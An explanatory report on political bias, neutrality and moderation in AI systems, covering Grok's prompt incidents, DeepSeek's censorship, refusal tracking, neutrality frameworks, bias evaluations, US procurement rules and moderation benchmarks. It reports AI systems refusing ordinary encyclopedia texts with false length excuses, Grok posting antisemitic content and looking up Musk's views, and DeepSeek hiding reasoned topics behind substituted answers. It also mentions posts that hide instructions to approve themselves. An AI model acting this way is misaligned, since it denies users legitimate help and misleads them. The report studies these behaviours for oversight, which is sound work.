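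The judge's errors cancel out only if they are the same with and without the guideline. If the guideline led Grok to cite more statistics on medical risks, GPT-5.4 would have to classify whether each dry statistic takes a side, and in the researchers' examples, some do. One of the five sample claims against abortion also accidentally repeats another, so the examples on that side were less varied. Having people label a few hundred of the claims would show how much these problems matter.

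Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested a reconstruction of the feature through xAI's developer interface, not the button itself. The live product may use a different version of Grok or extra instructions that X hasn't published. The posts were also old, and Grok could search a decade of later news about abortion. The audit therefore supports the claim that the guideline caused most of the pro-life lean in this setup. It doesn't show that anybody at X wanted the lean, since the guideline never mentions abortion.

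### Grok's prompt failures in 2025

xAI has itself blamed particular instructions for Grok's behaviour. In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who owns xAI, of spreading misinformation. They found out because Grok told them. An xAI engineer had added the instruction.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that an employee had altered Grok's instructions to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", and that this violated company policies, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also admitted the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. The company promised extra checks and a round-the-clock monitoring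 team. IT-Online reports that it also promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, a promise that later made the abortion audit possible.

Outsiders have only xAI's account of how the change came about. Even by that account, one person was able to insert a political message into replies across a major platform.

The July incident was worse. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Days later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI first responded with a filter, saying it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*). Musk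 said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to CBS News.

xAI then published a fuller explanation, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes at length. The company had run "multiple ablations and experiments", the same kind of test as in the abortion audit, and blamed three instructions. One told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to put matching earlier posts in a thread, however hateful, ahead of answering responsibly. The faulty update had been active for 16 hours, KEYT reports.

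The explanation is plausible, and it accounts for Musk's remark about compliance. But xAI gave only its conclusions, with no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each instruction. The line that Czopek describes is not among the three instructions xAI blamed, although it had been added only days earlier and sounds just as likely to cause trouble. Willison also noticed that the instruction about offending people was missing from the prompt history xAI had published, so anyone who read the public prompts that week would have missed one of the lines xAI later blamed. This is a reason for caution about the abortion audit, which relied on a published template.

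Grok 4, released the same month, had a different problem. When users asked "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but, because it could identify xAI as its maker, looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company responded by changing the system prompt. If xAI is right, nobody had instructed Grok to agree with Musk, and the behaviour came from the way the model had learned to reason, combined with a search tool. Users could catch it because Grok displayed its reasoning.

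### What DeepSeek reasoned but left out

Visible reasoning also helped researchers to audit DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. In February and March 2025, they asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each one. They then checked how many of the topic's words survived from the reasoning to the answer:

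relevance = topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning × 100

If the reasoning contains four words from the topic and the answer repeats one of them, the score is 25. A score of 0 means the model reasoned about the topic but mentioned none of it in its answer.

Outright refusals were rare. Twelve topics got no reply, and four of them returned the error message "Content Exists Risk". Another 72, or about 11%, scored 0. Neither happened with any of the 20 comparison topics, which included global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II. The topics that drew off-topic answers mostly involved criticism of China's government or leaders and calls for collective action. Law, politics and history had the highest rates.

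The comparison topics are not ideal because none concerned China, and an obscure Chinese subject might have confused the model for reasons unrelated to politics. However, the 37 Chinese topics on technology, science and the environment produced no refusals or off-topic answers. At the average rate, about four would have gone off topic. So a mention of China doesn't seem to be enough to trigger the behaviour.

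Qiu and colleagues also looked for subtler omissions. They had a related model, DeepSeek-V3, write answers from R1's reasoning, then compared these with R1's own answers. The word "transparency" was missing from R1's answers on 52 topics about specific events, and "government" from its answers on 66 broader topics. Words such as "innovation" were more common in R1's answers, and the researchers link these to the vocabulary of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

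This second test is weaker. The most common missing words included "objective", "dimension" and a word meaning "evaluate", which a model might well use while planning an answer ("I should evaluate this objectively"). DeepSeek-V3 was working from R1's notes and may have copied such words from them. "Innovation" is also an ordinary word in discussions of economic policy.

Chinese rules are a likely reason for the suppression. According to Qiu and colleagues, China's Interim Measures for AI services require conformity with state ideology and bar politically sensitive content. The topics that DeepSeek avoided are consistent with those rules and with earlier research, which found that Chinese censors tolerate some criticism but suppress calls to organise. This is still an inference from a pattern, because nobody outside the company has seen a decision to avoid any given subject.

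The audit also could not establish where the suppression happened. The error messages, which came with no reasoning, appear to come from a separate filter. The off-topic answers could come from training or from a later check on the output. One way to find out is to run the freely downloadable model on independent computers, where a filter on DeepSeek's servers would have no effect. Earlier researchers whom Qiu and colleagues cite found much more censorship in smaller versions of R1, which suggests that training explains at least part of it.

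### Refusals that changed without notice

A single audit can't show how a system changes as its developer updates it. To track these changes, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which they describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. It covers 421 topics, most from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, plus 20 that Chinese censors often target. About every two weeks, it sent GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and asked them to repeat it. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a model should have little reason to refuse other than the subject itself.

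The models refused from 1.2% (GPT-5) to 3.9% (GPT-4.1) of the pages. On topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a text about Taiwan in English. By April, it instead replaced the text with a statement that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". Users are less likely to notice a substitution than a refusal, because it can pass for an answer.

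OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less than earlier models, and the tracker's data confirmed this. Other changes were unannounced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1 went from refusing 20% of pages about Israel's global image to refusing 60%, while GPT-5's refusal rate for those pages did not increase. In the first week of September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20% of them, and GPT-4.1 reached 30% a week later.

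These percentages are based on very few pages. For GPT-5, the jump on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Dai and colleagues therefore sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Wikipedia page | Refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88, with the other 12 avoiding the request less openly |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
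| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

The refusals of the first two pages were clearly not due to chance. The third page shows a limitation of the method, because GPT-4.1 had not refused it in the regular checks. A page that a model refuses three times in four will pass a single check a quarter of the time, so small changes in the tracker can be noise. Dai and colleagues conclude that abortion refusals probably increased.

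They are more cautious about the reason. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September allowing private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills, and the war in Gaza was in the news throughout August. The timing suggests the change may have been a response to politics, but an unrelated technical update could also explain it. The models' explanations don't help much. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", citing its length, yet repeated more than 380 longer articles. Almost 70% of its refusals mentioned length.

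Few people ask a chatbot to reproduce encyclopedia pages, and a model that won't copy a page on medical abortion might still answer questions about it. The tracker is best at detecting that something changed. Researchers would have to follow up with ordinary questions to learn what users lost.

The same project directly tested a safety filter, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia pages, usually for violence. One flagged page was about Joe Biden's family and described the car crash that killed his first wife and their daughter. Unlike the chatbots, the filter gave stable results between published updates. Even a filter that is too broad can be easier to audit than a model, because its classifications are separate from the conversation.

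### Where the choice was made and who could see it

The table sorts the cases by the kind of decision. "Intended" refers to the effect on the output, since someone can write an instruction on purpose without foreseeing its effect.

| Case | Where the choice was made | Was the effect intended? | Could outsiders see the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-life lean in "Explain this post" | Prompt for a product feature | Unknown | Yes, in the published template |
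| Grok on "white genocide" | System prompt | Yes, by one employee, according to xAI | No, until xAI explained it |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | System prompt | No, according to xAI | Only in part |
| Grok looking up Musk's views | Probably training, combined with web search | No, according to xAI | Only the behaviour, in its displayed reasoning |
| DeepSeek's missing answers | Training, a filter or both | Probably | Only the behaviour, by comparing reasoning with answers |
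| OpenAI models' new refusals | Unknown | Unknown | Only the behaviour, by repeated testing |
| Moderation endpoint's violence flags | Filter | Flagging violence, yes; flagging biographies, probably not | Only the verdicts, by submitting texts |

A developer's intention is a poor guide to how serious a case is. The antisemitic posts were apparently an accident, and the slant on abortion may have been too. A rule that punished only deliberate slant would miss both, and usually only the companies could prove what they had intended.

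A developer's choice is much easier to see in a prompt than in training. A prompt is written in ordinary language that a company can publish, outsiders can test line by line, and staff can correct within hours. None of this is possible with training. The Decoder points out that xAI discloses little about Grok's training data or about how it shapes the model's behaviour, even though the prompts are public. A company under pressure to publish its prompts could move a political preference into training, where it would be much harder to find.

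Repeated testing works for any of these layers, but it costs money. Dai and colleagues estimate that checking DeepSeek and the two OpenAI models every week for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in fees, which is a small expense for a regulator but a large one for a graduate student. Sending each page 100 times, as they did for abortion, would cost proportionally more.

### What developers publish about contested topics

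Some developers also publish the behaviour they are aiming for, so auditors can compare the output with it. The most detailed example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), separates fixed rules from defaults that "can be overridden by users or developers".

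Political balance is one of the defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the headings of the February 2025 version with their levels of authority. The defaults that users can change include "Assume an objective point of view" and a heading about presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. A third default is that "no topic is off limits", apart from the document's restrictions on harmful content. When OpenAI released that version, it said it was embracing intellectual freedom "no matter how challenging or controversial a topic may be".

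The Model Spec makes objectivity a default, which means that users and businesses can override it. This helps a debating student who wants a one-sided speech. But a business that builds a product on the model can also ask for a particular slant, and the person reading the product's output may never learn of it. The Model Spec has a heading against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, but a company that adds an instruction like "challenge mainstream narratives" could sincerely deny that it was manipulating anyone.

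The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reports that OpenAI dropped the phrase "politically unbiased" from a policy document, while a spokesperson said that objectivity remained central to its approach. The change may reflect a realistic view of what a developer can promise, and it does not by itself show how the models behave.

xAI's published guidance on contested topics is closer to the product. Its prompts are the instructions Grok actually receives, at least when the public copy is complete, whereas the Model Spec describes a goal that training may or may not achieve. An auditor can delete a line from a prompt and measure the effect within a day. With the Model Spec, the auditor can only check whether the output matches the goal. The new refusals of abortion pages, for example, sit awkwardly with the statement that no topic is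 off limits, although GPT-5 justified them by citing dangerous procedural details, which the restrictions on harmful content might cover.

Both companies ask their models to be objective. For Grok, that request appears in the same guideline that produced the pro-life lean, right after the words about challenging mainstream narratives.

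## Whether an AI system can be politically neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that there is no neutral way to answer a political question, if neutrality means favouring no political viewpoint over another. Their argument has three premises: neutrality needs a starting point that nobody disputes, models pick up leanings as people build and use them, and full neutrality would sometimes be undesirable anyway. If they are right, asking a model to be objective wrongly assumes that a neutral answer exists.

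How well these premises hold depends on the request. One person might ask a chatbot whether the death penalty should be abolished, which is a dispute about values. Another might ask whether human activity is warming the climate, which scientists have settled but partisans still argue about. A student might ask the chatbot to polish an essay defending the death penalty.

### Testing the impossibility argument

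The premise about starting points is that every position on the political spectrum is political. Wanting to execute only mass murderers, for example, is a moderate position on the death penalty, but it is still a political one. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even wanting to hear everyone out rests on values such as tolerance. And no one could confirm that a system was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden.

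All this applies to the death penalty question, where the chatbot must decide whether to begin with murder victims or wrongful convictions. It applies less well to the climate question, because the evidence provides a starting point outside politics and an answer halfway between the parties would be wrong. But an accurate answer pleases one party more. Michigan Public (2025) quotes Okolo, of the Brookings Institution, as saying that some people see basic scientific facts as left-leaning or "woke". For the essay, the starting point is the student's own draft. An edit is neutral towards the student's opinion if it leaves that opinion as strong as it was, and a reader can check this without a theory of the political centre.

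*IssueBench* and the editing tests provide good evidence for the premise about leanings. Models also answer partly at random, so one that argues for abolition half the time and against it half the time is balanced on average but gives nobody a balanced answer. But Fisher and colleagues claim only that removing all bias is technically impossible at present. Developers can reduce a bias they can measure, as they could with the student's essay.

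Neutrality is also more desirable in some cases than in others. There are strong reasons for a neutral answer on the death penalty, because it lets people make up their own minds and respects reasonable disagreement. But when one side of a dispute relies on worse information, as on climate change, treating the sides equally means repeating misinformation. And if a student wants help with a one-sided essay in favor of the death penalty, a model that inserted the case for abolition would be doing the job badly. Fisher and colleagues add that some users prefer a model with opinions and that American companies have free speech rights.

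The argument therefore rules out a system that is neutral in every sense on every request, but it leaves open whether some systems are less biased than others.

### Neutrality by degrees

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build their proposals on this idea. Some comparisons of neutrality are possible even if no perfectly neutral point exists. For example, a model that will write an essay for abolition but refuses to write one against it is less neutral than a model that will write both.

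They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a system's behaviour across many users, and the last to the whole market.

| Approximation | What happens | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose useful information; refusing only one side is itself a bias |
| Avoidance | It offers related facts instead of an answer | Users get frustrated, and a fact such as current school spending can sound like an endorsement |
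| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable; answers grow long and may give weak views equal standing |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the bias | The answer can still influence people who read the label |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't personalise, and the answer everyone gets may lean |
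| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | It reinforces what people already think |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Contradictory answers confuse people, and unsafe systems may spread |

A developer can't adopt all eight approaches, since uniform neutrality rules out the tailoring that reflective neutrality requires. Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, which also counts against both kinds of transparency. Diversity requires systems that lean in different directions, but Fisher and colleagues note that most current models lean liberal.

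A way of approximating neutrality that suits one question can be wrong for another. Fisher and colleagues tested which approximations four models used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented a range of views in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most cautious model, also gave a range of views on 69% of the questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and a human check of small samples found 75% agreement.

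### Asking both sides whether an answer is fair

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines neutrality by the approval of people who disagree, rather than by locating a political centre. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, calls the standard "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, the best default answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on every side. People can approve of an answer without liking it or agreeing with it. The idea comes from Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, under which editors aim for text that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as an accurate account of their positions.

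To measure it, researchers would write several answers, survey each side about each one and compare the approval rates. The figures below are invented.

| Answer about the death penalty | Supporters who approve | Abolitionists who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping it | 85% | 20% |
| Gives both cases briefly | 55% | 55% |
| Gives both cases in detail | 60% | 70% |
| Says only that the subject is complex | 15% | 15% |

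Requiring strictly equal approval would select the brief answer, even though both sides prefer the detailed one. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which would select the detailed answer, because at least 60% of each side approve of it. That version seems better, since it never makes both sides worse off just to equalize their approval. Surveying people about every possible answer would be impractical, so Stray suggests training a reward model to predict their approval.

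Stray rejects the simpler goal of a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind. A developer could train a model not to change how people intend to vote, but the model would have to hide good arguments or lie about them. In Stray's view, therefore, the two-point shift towards Biden in the study by Potter and colleagues is proof of bias only if the models persuaded people by leaving things out rather than with good reasons.

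Somebody must still decide which groups count as sides. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, but thinks a survey could realistically cover only three to five groups. Approval may also be low for any answer. Partisans tend to see even careful news reports as hostile, and Stray suggests that only 20% of each side might approve of the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. If developers trained AI systems on these surveys, partisans would also have a reason to withhold approval until the answer shifted toward their view.

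The climate question is a harder test because approval measures whether people feel represented, not whether they are right. Many sceptics might not approve of an answer that describes their case accurately and then explains why the evidence is against it. Stray gives the example of the shape of the Earth, on which a chatbot needn't hedge for most users but should address the best flat-Earth arguments when the user believes them or when a public decision depends on them. The definition offers little guidance for the student's essay, because the student didn't ask for a balanced answer.

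### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralism is the aim of having an AI system present or serve a range of reasonable views instead of one answer. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguish three forms. An "Overton" pluralist model shows the range of reasonable answers in one reply, a "steerable" one adapts to a chosen perspective, and a "distributional" one gives each answer as often as people in a population would. For example, if 60% of a city's residents support banning cars from its centre, a distributional model would support the ban in about 60% of its replies to that question.

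| Form | What the 1,000 residents get |
|---|---|
| Showing a range | Everyone gets the case for and the case against |
| Adapting to the user | Supporters get the case for, opponents the case against |
| Matching the population | About 600 get the case for and 400 the case against, at random |

Showing a range of views protects users from flattery, since nobody hears only their own side. But each resident gets the same two cases, so their arguments may still become more alike if they all borrow from the reply. Showing a range also carries the greatest risk of false balance. On climate change, a reply that gives both camps equal space suggests that the evidence is evenly split.

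Adapting to each user preserves the differences between people but does little to broaden anyone's views, and it can easily become flattery. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce what they already believe, so a company that tunes its models for user satisfaction has a reason to adapt them too much. One safeguard is to adapt the style of an answer without changing its substance. OpenAI describes its personalisation settings as controls over tone that "don't change the facts".

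A model that gives each answer as often as the population does preserves the spread of opinion, and it doesn't flatter users because its answers don't depend on who is asking. But each user sees only one side, chosen at random, and views are weighted by popularity instead of evidence. If 20% of a country denied that the climate was warming, a perfectly matched model would tell one user in five that it wasn't. This approach makes more sense for simulating a survey than for advising a voter.

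### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure even-handedness

Companies need a cheaper method than surveying every side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of prompts asking for the same kind of help from opposing positions, such as essays defending Democratic healthcare policy and the Republican alternative. A grading model compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader separately records whether replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

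Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics in November 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to matter. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt, which may explain part of its lower score. But Gemini had none either and came first. Using Claude to grade Claude is a concern, but GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time on a subsample. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two grading models differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed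 pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) examines single replies to about 500 questions written by staff, five for each of 100 topics. The wording of the questions ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

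The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions biased the replies more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed any political bias. Most of those conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the estimate is a poor measure of how the chatbot handles political questions. At the mid-2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, 0.01% would be 260,000 responses a day.

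A score of 94% on Anthropic's test can't be compared with a score of about 0.1 on OpenAI's, because Anthropic's test measures how similar two replies are in quality, while OpenAI's measures how severe the faults are in a single reply. Both companies have since released newer models.

### What the scores miss

A high score for even-handedness doesn't mean that the replies are true. A model that argued equally well that the climate is warming and that it isn't could score well on paired prompts, while a model that honestly gave weaker evidence for the false claim could lose points. The scores also don't measure variety, so a model could score well while giving every student the same two essays, one for each party.

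Neither test covers the student's request. Anthropic's listed tasks include persuasive essays, stories and jokes, but not editing a user's draft. OpenAI tested answers to questions rather than edits, and it excluded replies that use web search, where the choice of sources can introduce bias. Both tests focus on American politics, and Anthropic's covers only the first reply in a conversation.

Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt used in its own app, but businesses that build on Claude can give it other values, within the company's usage policy. A score for the app therefore doesn't show that a product with a different prompt is neutral. The most useful addition to the test would be to ask people on each side whether they find the replies fair, as Stray proposes, because models trained to score well with an automated grader may learn only what that grader counts as balanced.

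### "Ideological neutrality" in federal contracts

Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its scores to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". President Trump's Executive Order 14319, signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

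The exception for visible judgements resembles the transparency approximations, and the word "intentionally" leaves out accidental slants.

Supporters argue that the government is acting as a customer. The order (Federal Register, 2025) says Washington should hesitate to regulate private AI but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It cites a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports concerns that such models could undermine Republican and conservative causes. The Democratic lean reported in *IssueBench* gives that worry some support, although it doesn't show that any developer intended the lean.

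Critics object that the government would be deciding what counts as neutral. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025), itself takes a side by describing diversity, equity and inclusion as among the most "destructive" ideologies. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal think tank, argues that companies will have to conform to the administration's views, and Brookings published a comparison of the order with China's control of AI output. R Street, a free-market think tank, considers neutrality a worthy goal that doesn't translate into enforceable policy. In *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) asks whether the order is a constitutional use of the government's power to choose what it buys or a violation of the First Amendment.

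*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) set out how federal agencies should apply the order's principles. The memo, issued in December 2025 by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Sellers must provide basic documentation and a way to report biased output, and agencies may ask for system prompts and the results of paired-prompt tests. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the order's reference to diversity programmes, and exempts national security systems.

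Agencies have since written very different contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, requires that a system's default answers not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", even unintentionally. Contractors must test for bias, fix it at their own expense and accept that the department may withhold payment. Taken literally, the clause protects the view that the climate isn't warming, which conflicts with its own requirement for factual answers.

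The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, by contrast loosened its neutrality requirement. Contractors had objected that they often resell models they don't control and can't guarantee neutrality, according to the news report *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause dropped the ban on partisan judgements and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

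Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries about that phrase. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that ideological content could mean "very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a seller.

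The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is due to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a day later the Pentagon issued contract templates that its branches can adapt, but stressed that complying with the White House's directives is mandatory. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

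## How accurately and consistently AI moderates posts

A moderation system decides whether other people's posts stay online, whereas neutrality tests and contract clauses deal with what an AI system itself writes. Readers can't object to the removal of a post they never saw, so it matters how often the system applies a platform's rules correctly and whether it treats similar posts alike.

### From trained classifiers to written instructions

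Suppose a platform allows insults aimed at politicians but decides to ban those that mock a disability. If it uses a trained classifier, staff have to label a new set of posts by hand and retrain the classifier, because it learns the rule only from examples of how people applied it.

With policy-as-prompt moderation, staff only have to add the new rule to the model's instructions. The platform's software sends the model these instructions with each post, and the model returns a verdict, often with the rule it applied and a reason. The software then acts on the verdict or passes the post to a person. If the system starts removing news reports about a politician's illness, staff can add a sentence exempting such reports. They don't have to retrain the model, but they must test the new wording because it may change the verdicts on other posts.

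Reddit is moving rule enforcement from Automod, which looks for exact keywords, to a newer AI tool called Rules Hub, which judges whether a post matches the intent of a rule. According to the design company ZURB, one volunteer moderator complained that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules, and a Reddit executive conceded that it was "not even close" to replacing Automod.

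### What a rule loses when it becomes a prompt

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that giving a model the rules leaves out much of what makes moderation work. On a large platform, specialists draft a policy, moderators try it on real posts, and outside experts suggest changes. Moderators develop a shared understanding of the policy that goes beyond its text. For a model, all of that has to be written into the prompt, and the model may not interpret the words as the specialists meant them.

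The platform's prompt also sits below the model developer's instructions in what Neumann and colleagues call a "prompt stack". If a forum for war reporters permits graphic photographs, the model might still flag them because its developer made it cautious about violence. People can also attack the prompt directly, for example by writing a post that contains a hidden instruction to approve it.

In communities that moderate themselves, volunteers who leave enforcement to a model stop learning where the rules fail, and they may start writing only rules that a model can follow. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should assist human decisions rather than replace them, partly because a model can't take responsibility for a removal.

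This is an argument about likely effects, not an experimental finding. A platform could continue its discussions and revise the prompt after each one. The older classifiers also reflected people's deliberation poorly.

Small additions to a prompt can change who gets moderated. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) gave chatbots 400 personas with strong political positions and asked them to identify hateful posts. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but precision (the share of flagged posts that really are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags) shifted in line with each persona's ideology. A platform that checked only accuracy would miss this kind of political slant.

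### Recent test results

*PluRule* (2026), one of the hardest tests, uses the rules of 1,989 Reddit communities. It pairs a comment that broke a community's rule with one from the same discussion that didn't. For each comment, a model must name the broken rule or answer "none". A model that always answers "none" scores 50%.

Mazzoni and Failla (October 2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, ran two newer systems, Jev and Laya, on this test and four others. Both take instructions as a chatbot does but return a choice and a probability rather than text. The researchers also varied whether the systems were given the written rules, the five most similar past decisions, or both. The table gives percentages on *PluRule*, with earlier results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

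| System | Fully correct answers | Violations matched to the right rule | Permitted comments left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no rule broken" | 50.0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, without the surrounding discussion | 55.0 | 40.9 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with the most helpful context | 57.7 | | |
| Jev, rules only | 48.4 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 53.6 | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3 | 26.5 | 90.0 |

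Jev got its best score mostly by being cautious about flagging comments. Given only past decisions, it left most comments alone and identified about a quarter of the violations. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about three in ten permitted comments. OpenAI has released stronger models since, but *PluRule* also reports that larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. It reports that common rules, such as those on civility, were easier to enforce than local ones.

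Past decisions helped Jev most with Facebook's hate speech policy, which the test divides into 41 categories. Jev chose the exact answer for 29.4% of sentences when given only the categories, and for 51.6% when also given similar past cases. Laya gained much less from the examples and often flagged nearly everything. Jev's improvement supports the claim by Neumann and colleagues that written rules leave out much of what guides a decision, and suggests that supplying past cases can partly fill the gap. However, Mazzoni and Failla warn that old decisions can carry old biases.

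Broad judgements of harm are easier. On 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky, Jev separated safe from unsafe posts with 86.7% accuracy when it had past decisions, while calling every post safe would have been 70% accurate. Its confidence scores were also a fairly good guide to whether it was right. It gave a confidence of at least 0.8 on 72% of the posts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct, so a platform could automate them and send the rest to people. On *PluRule*, the same cut-off covered 41% of comments, and only 68% of those verdicts were correct.

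Models have particular trouble when several rules apply to the same post. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test with 2,166 combinations of images and text, found that models could often identify the relevant evidence but failed to determine how the rules interacted, or to change a verdict when given missing context. Models can struggle even with a single rule that is easy to state. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that models applying Wikipedia's neutrality policy often made unrelated changes, such as grammar corrections, that expert editors had not made.

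### Why most removals could be wrong

Half of the comments in *PluRule* break a rule, but hardly any posts on a real platform do, so a system with the same error rates would be wrong in a larger share of the posts it flags there. If 0.1% of a billion posts break a particular rule, a system that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would correctly flag 900,000 posts and wrongly flag about 10 million.

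- Violations removed: 90% of 1 million = 900,000
- Permitted posts removed: 1% of 999 million = 9.99 million
- Share of removals that are wrong: 9.99 / (0.9 + 9.99) = 92%

The system handles 99% of posts correctly, yet more than nine in ten of its removals are mistakes. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because a system that removed nothing would handle 99.9% of posts correctly. The share of permitted posts that the system flags matters far more. The table shows its effect for the same billion posts and 90% catch rate.

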